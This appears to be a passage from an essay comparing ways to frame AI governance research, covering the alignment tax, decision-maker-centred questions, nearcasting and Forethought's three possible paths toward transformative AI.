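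Stein-Perlman uses the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI safe, as an example of working backwards from success. Developers will build safe AI only if they are willing to pay that extra cost. If safe AI costs 30 percent more than unsafe AI and companies will pay only 10 percent more, technical researchers can lower the cost of safe AI, or governments can use fines to make unsafe AI more expensive. Working backwards puts technical work and policy in the same calculation, though Dafoe's clusters would put them in separate parts of the agenda.

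### Starting from decisions or from today's world

Research helps only if somebody uses it, so Stein-Perlman also suggests starting with the people and organisations that make important decisions. The researcher asks what these decision-makers could do, which of those actions would be good, what incentives they have, and how to persuade them. An AI company, for example, could open itself to an outside auditor, merge with a rival, or promise to stop its own project and help a company that is further ahead. It might be willing to take a useful step that its managers had not considered.

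Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, organise their list largely by policy tools and places, with headings such as computing power, corporate governance and China. For most topics, they first explain how the work could reduce risk. Many of their questions are much more concrete than "will the world be unipolar?" For example, they ask how much voluntary safety standards have reduced accidents in other industries. Good data are scarce and the effect of a standard is hard to isolate, but they think some people should try to answer this. They also ask how to stop companies from cheating on AI safety tests, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests.

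This approach shows who would use an answer, which the four divisions don't. But it can hide disagreements about the future. Barnard doubts that international agreements on AI will matter much, while the MIRI team's favoured scenario depends on one, and a list of tools and institutions doesn't show a newcomer who is right. Both lists mention the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and Barnard wants to know what made it so effective. A good answer would help settle whether the MIRI team's plan is realistic.

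Karnofsky proposed another starting point, which he calls nearcasting. In his definition, quoted by Stein-Perlman, researchers try to answer strategic questions assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". They might imagine that one of today's leading companies is a year away from building it, a rival is six months behind, and both use current methods. They can then ask what the company should do with its six-month lead and whom it should tell.

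Nearcasting fixes the arrival date, the pathway and the main powers together, so researchers can see how they interact. For example, the leading company might want to use its lead to run safety tests but be unable to, because a rival could steal the model first. A researcher who studied arrival dates and polarity separately could miss this conflict. Researchers can then change one assumption at a time, such as the size of the lead, and check whether their advice still holds.

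The obvious weakness is that the world may change a great deal before transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that researchers should study which large changes AI will cause first, because early changes affect who holds power and what tools people have when later ones come. It compares three possible paths:

| Path | What happens first | What to prepare |
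|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up industry and science while many people lose their jobs | Rules for human-level AI agents, and limits on concentrated power |
| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information and make decisions | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans for cooperation on a large scale |

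All three happen before superintelligence, so the before/after division would put them in the same part, although they require different work. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture. The same bias could affect nearcasting, and it could lead people to overestimate how much they can influence sudden takeoffs.

Evidence since then gives some support to planning for the silent path. METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, while economic statistics show little change. Companies may therefore have to manage very fast AI research before governments have learned from a large economic upheaval.

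People can also try to change the order. If the silent path is the most dangerous, funders could speed up work on AI tools that help governments negotiate and check agreements, so those tools are in use before superintelligence arrives.
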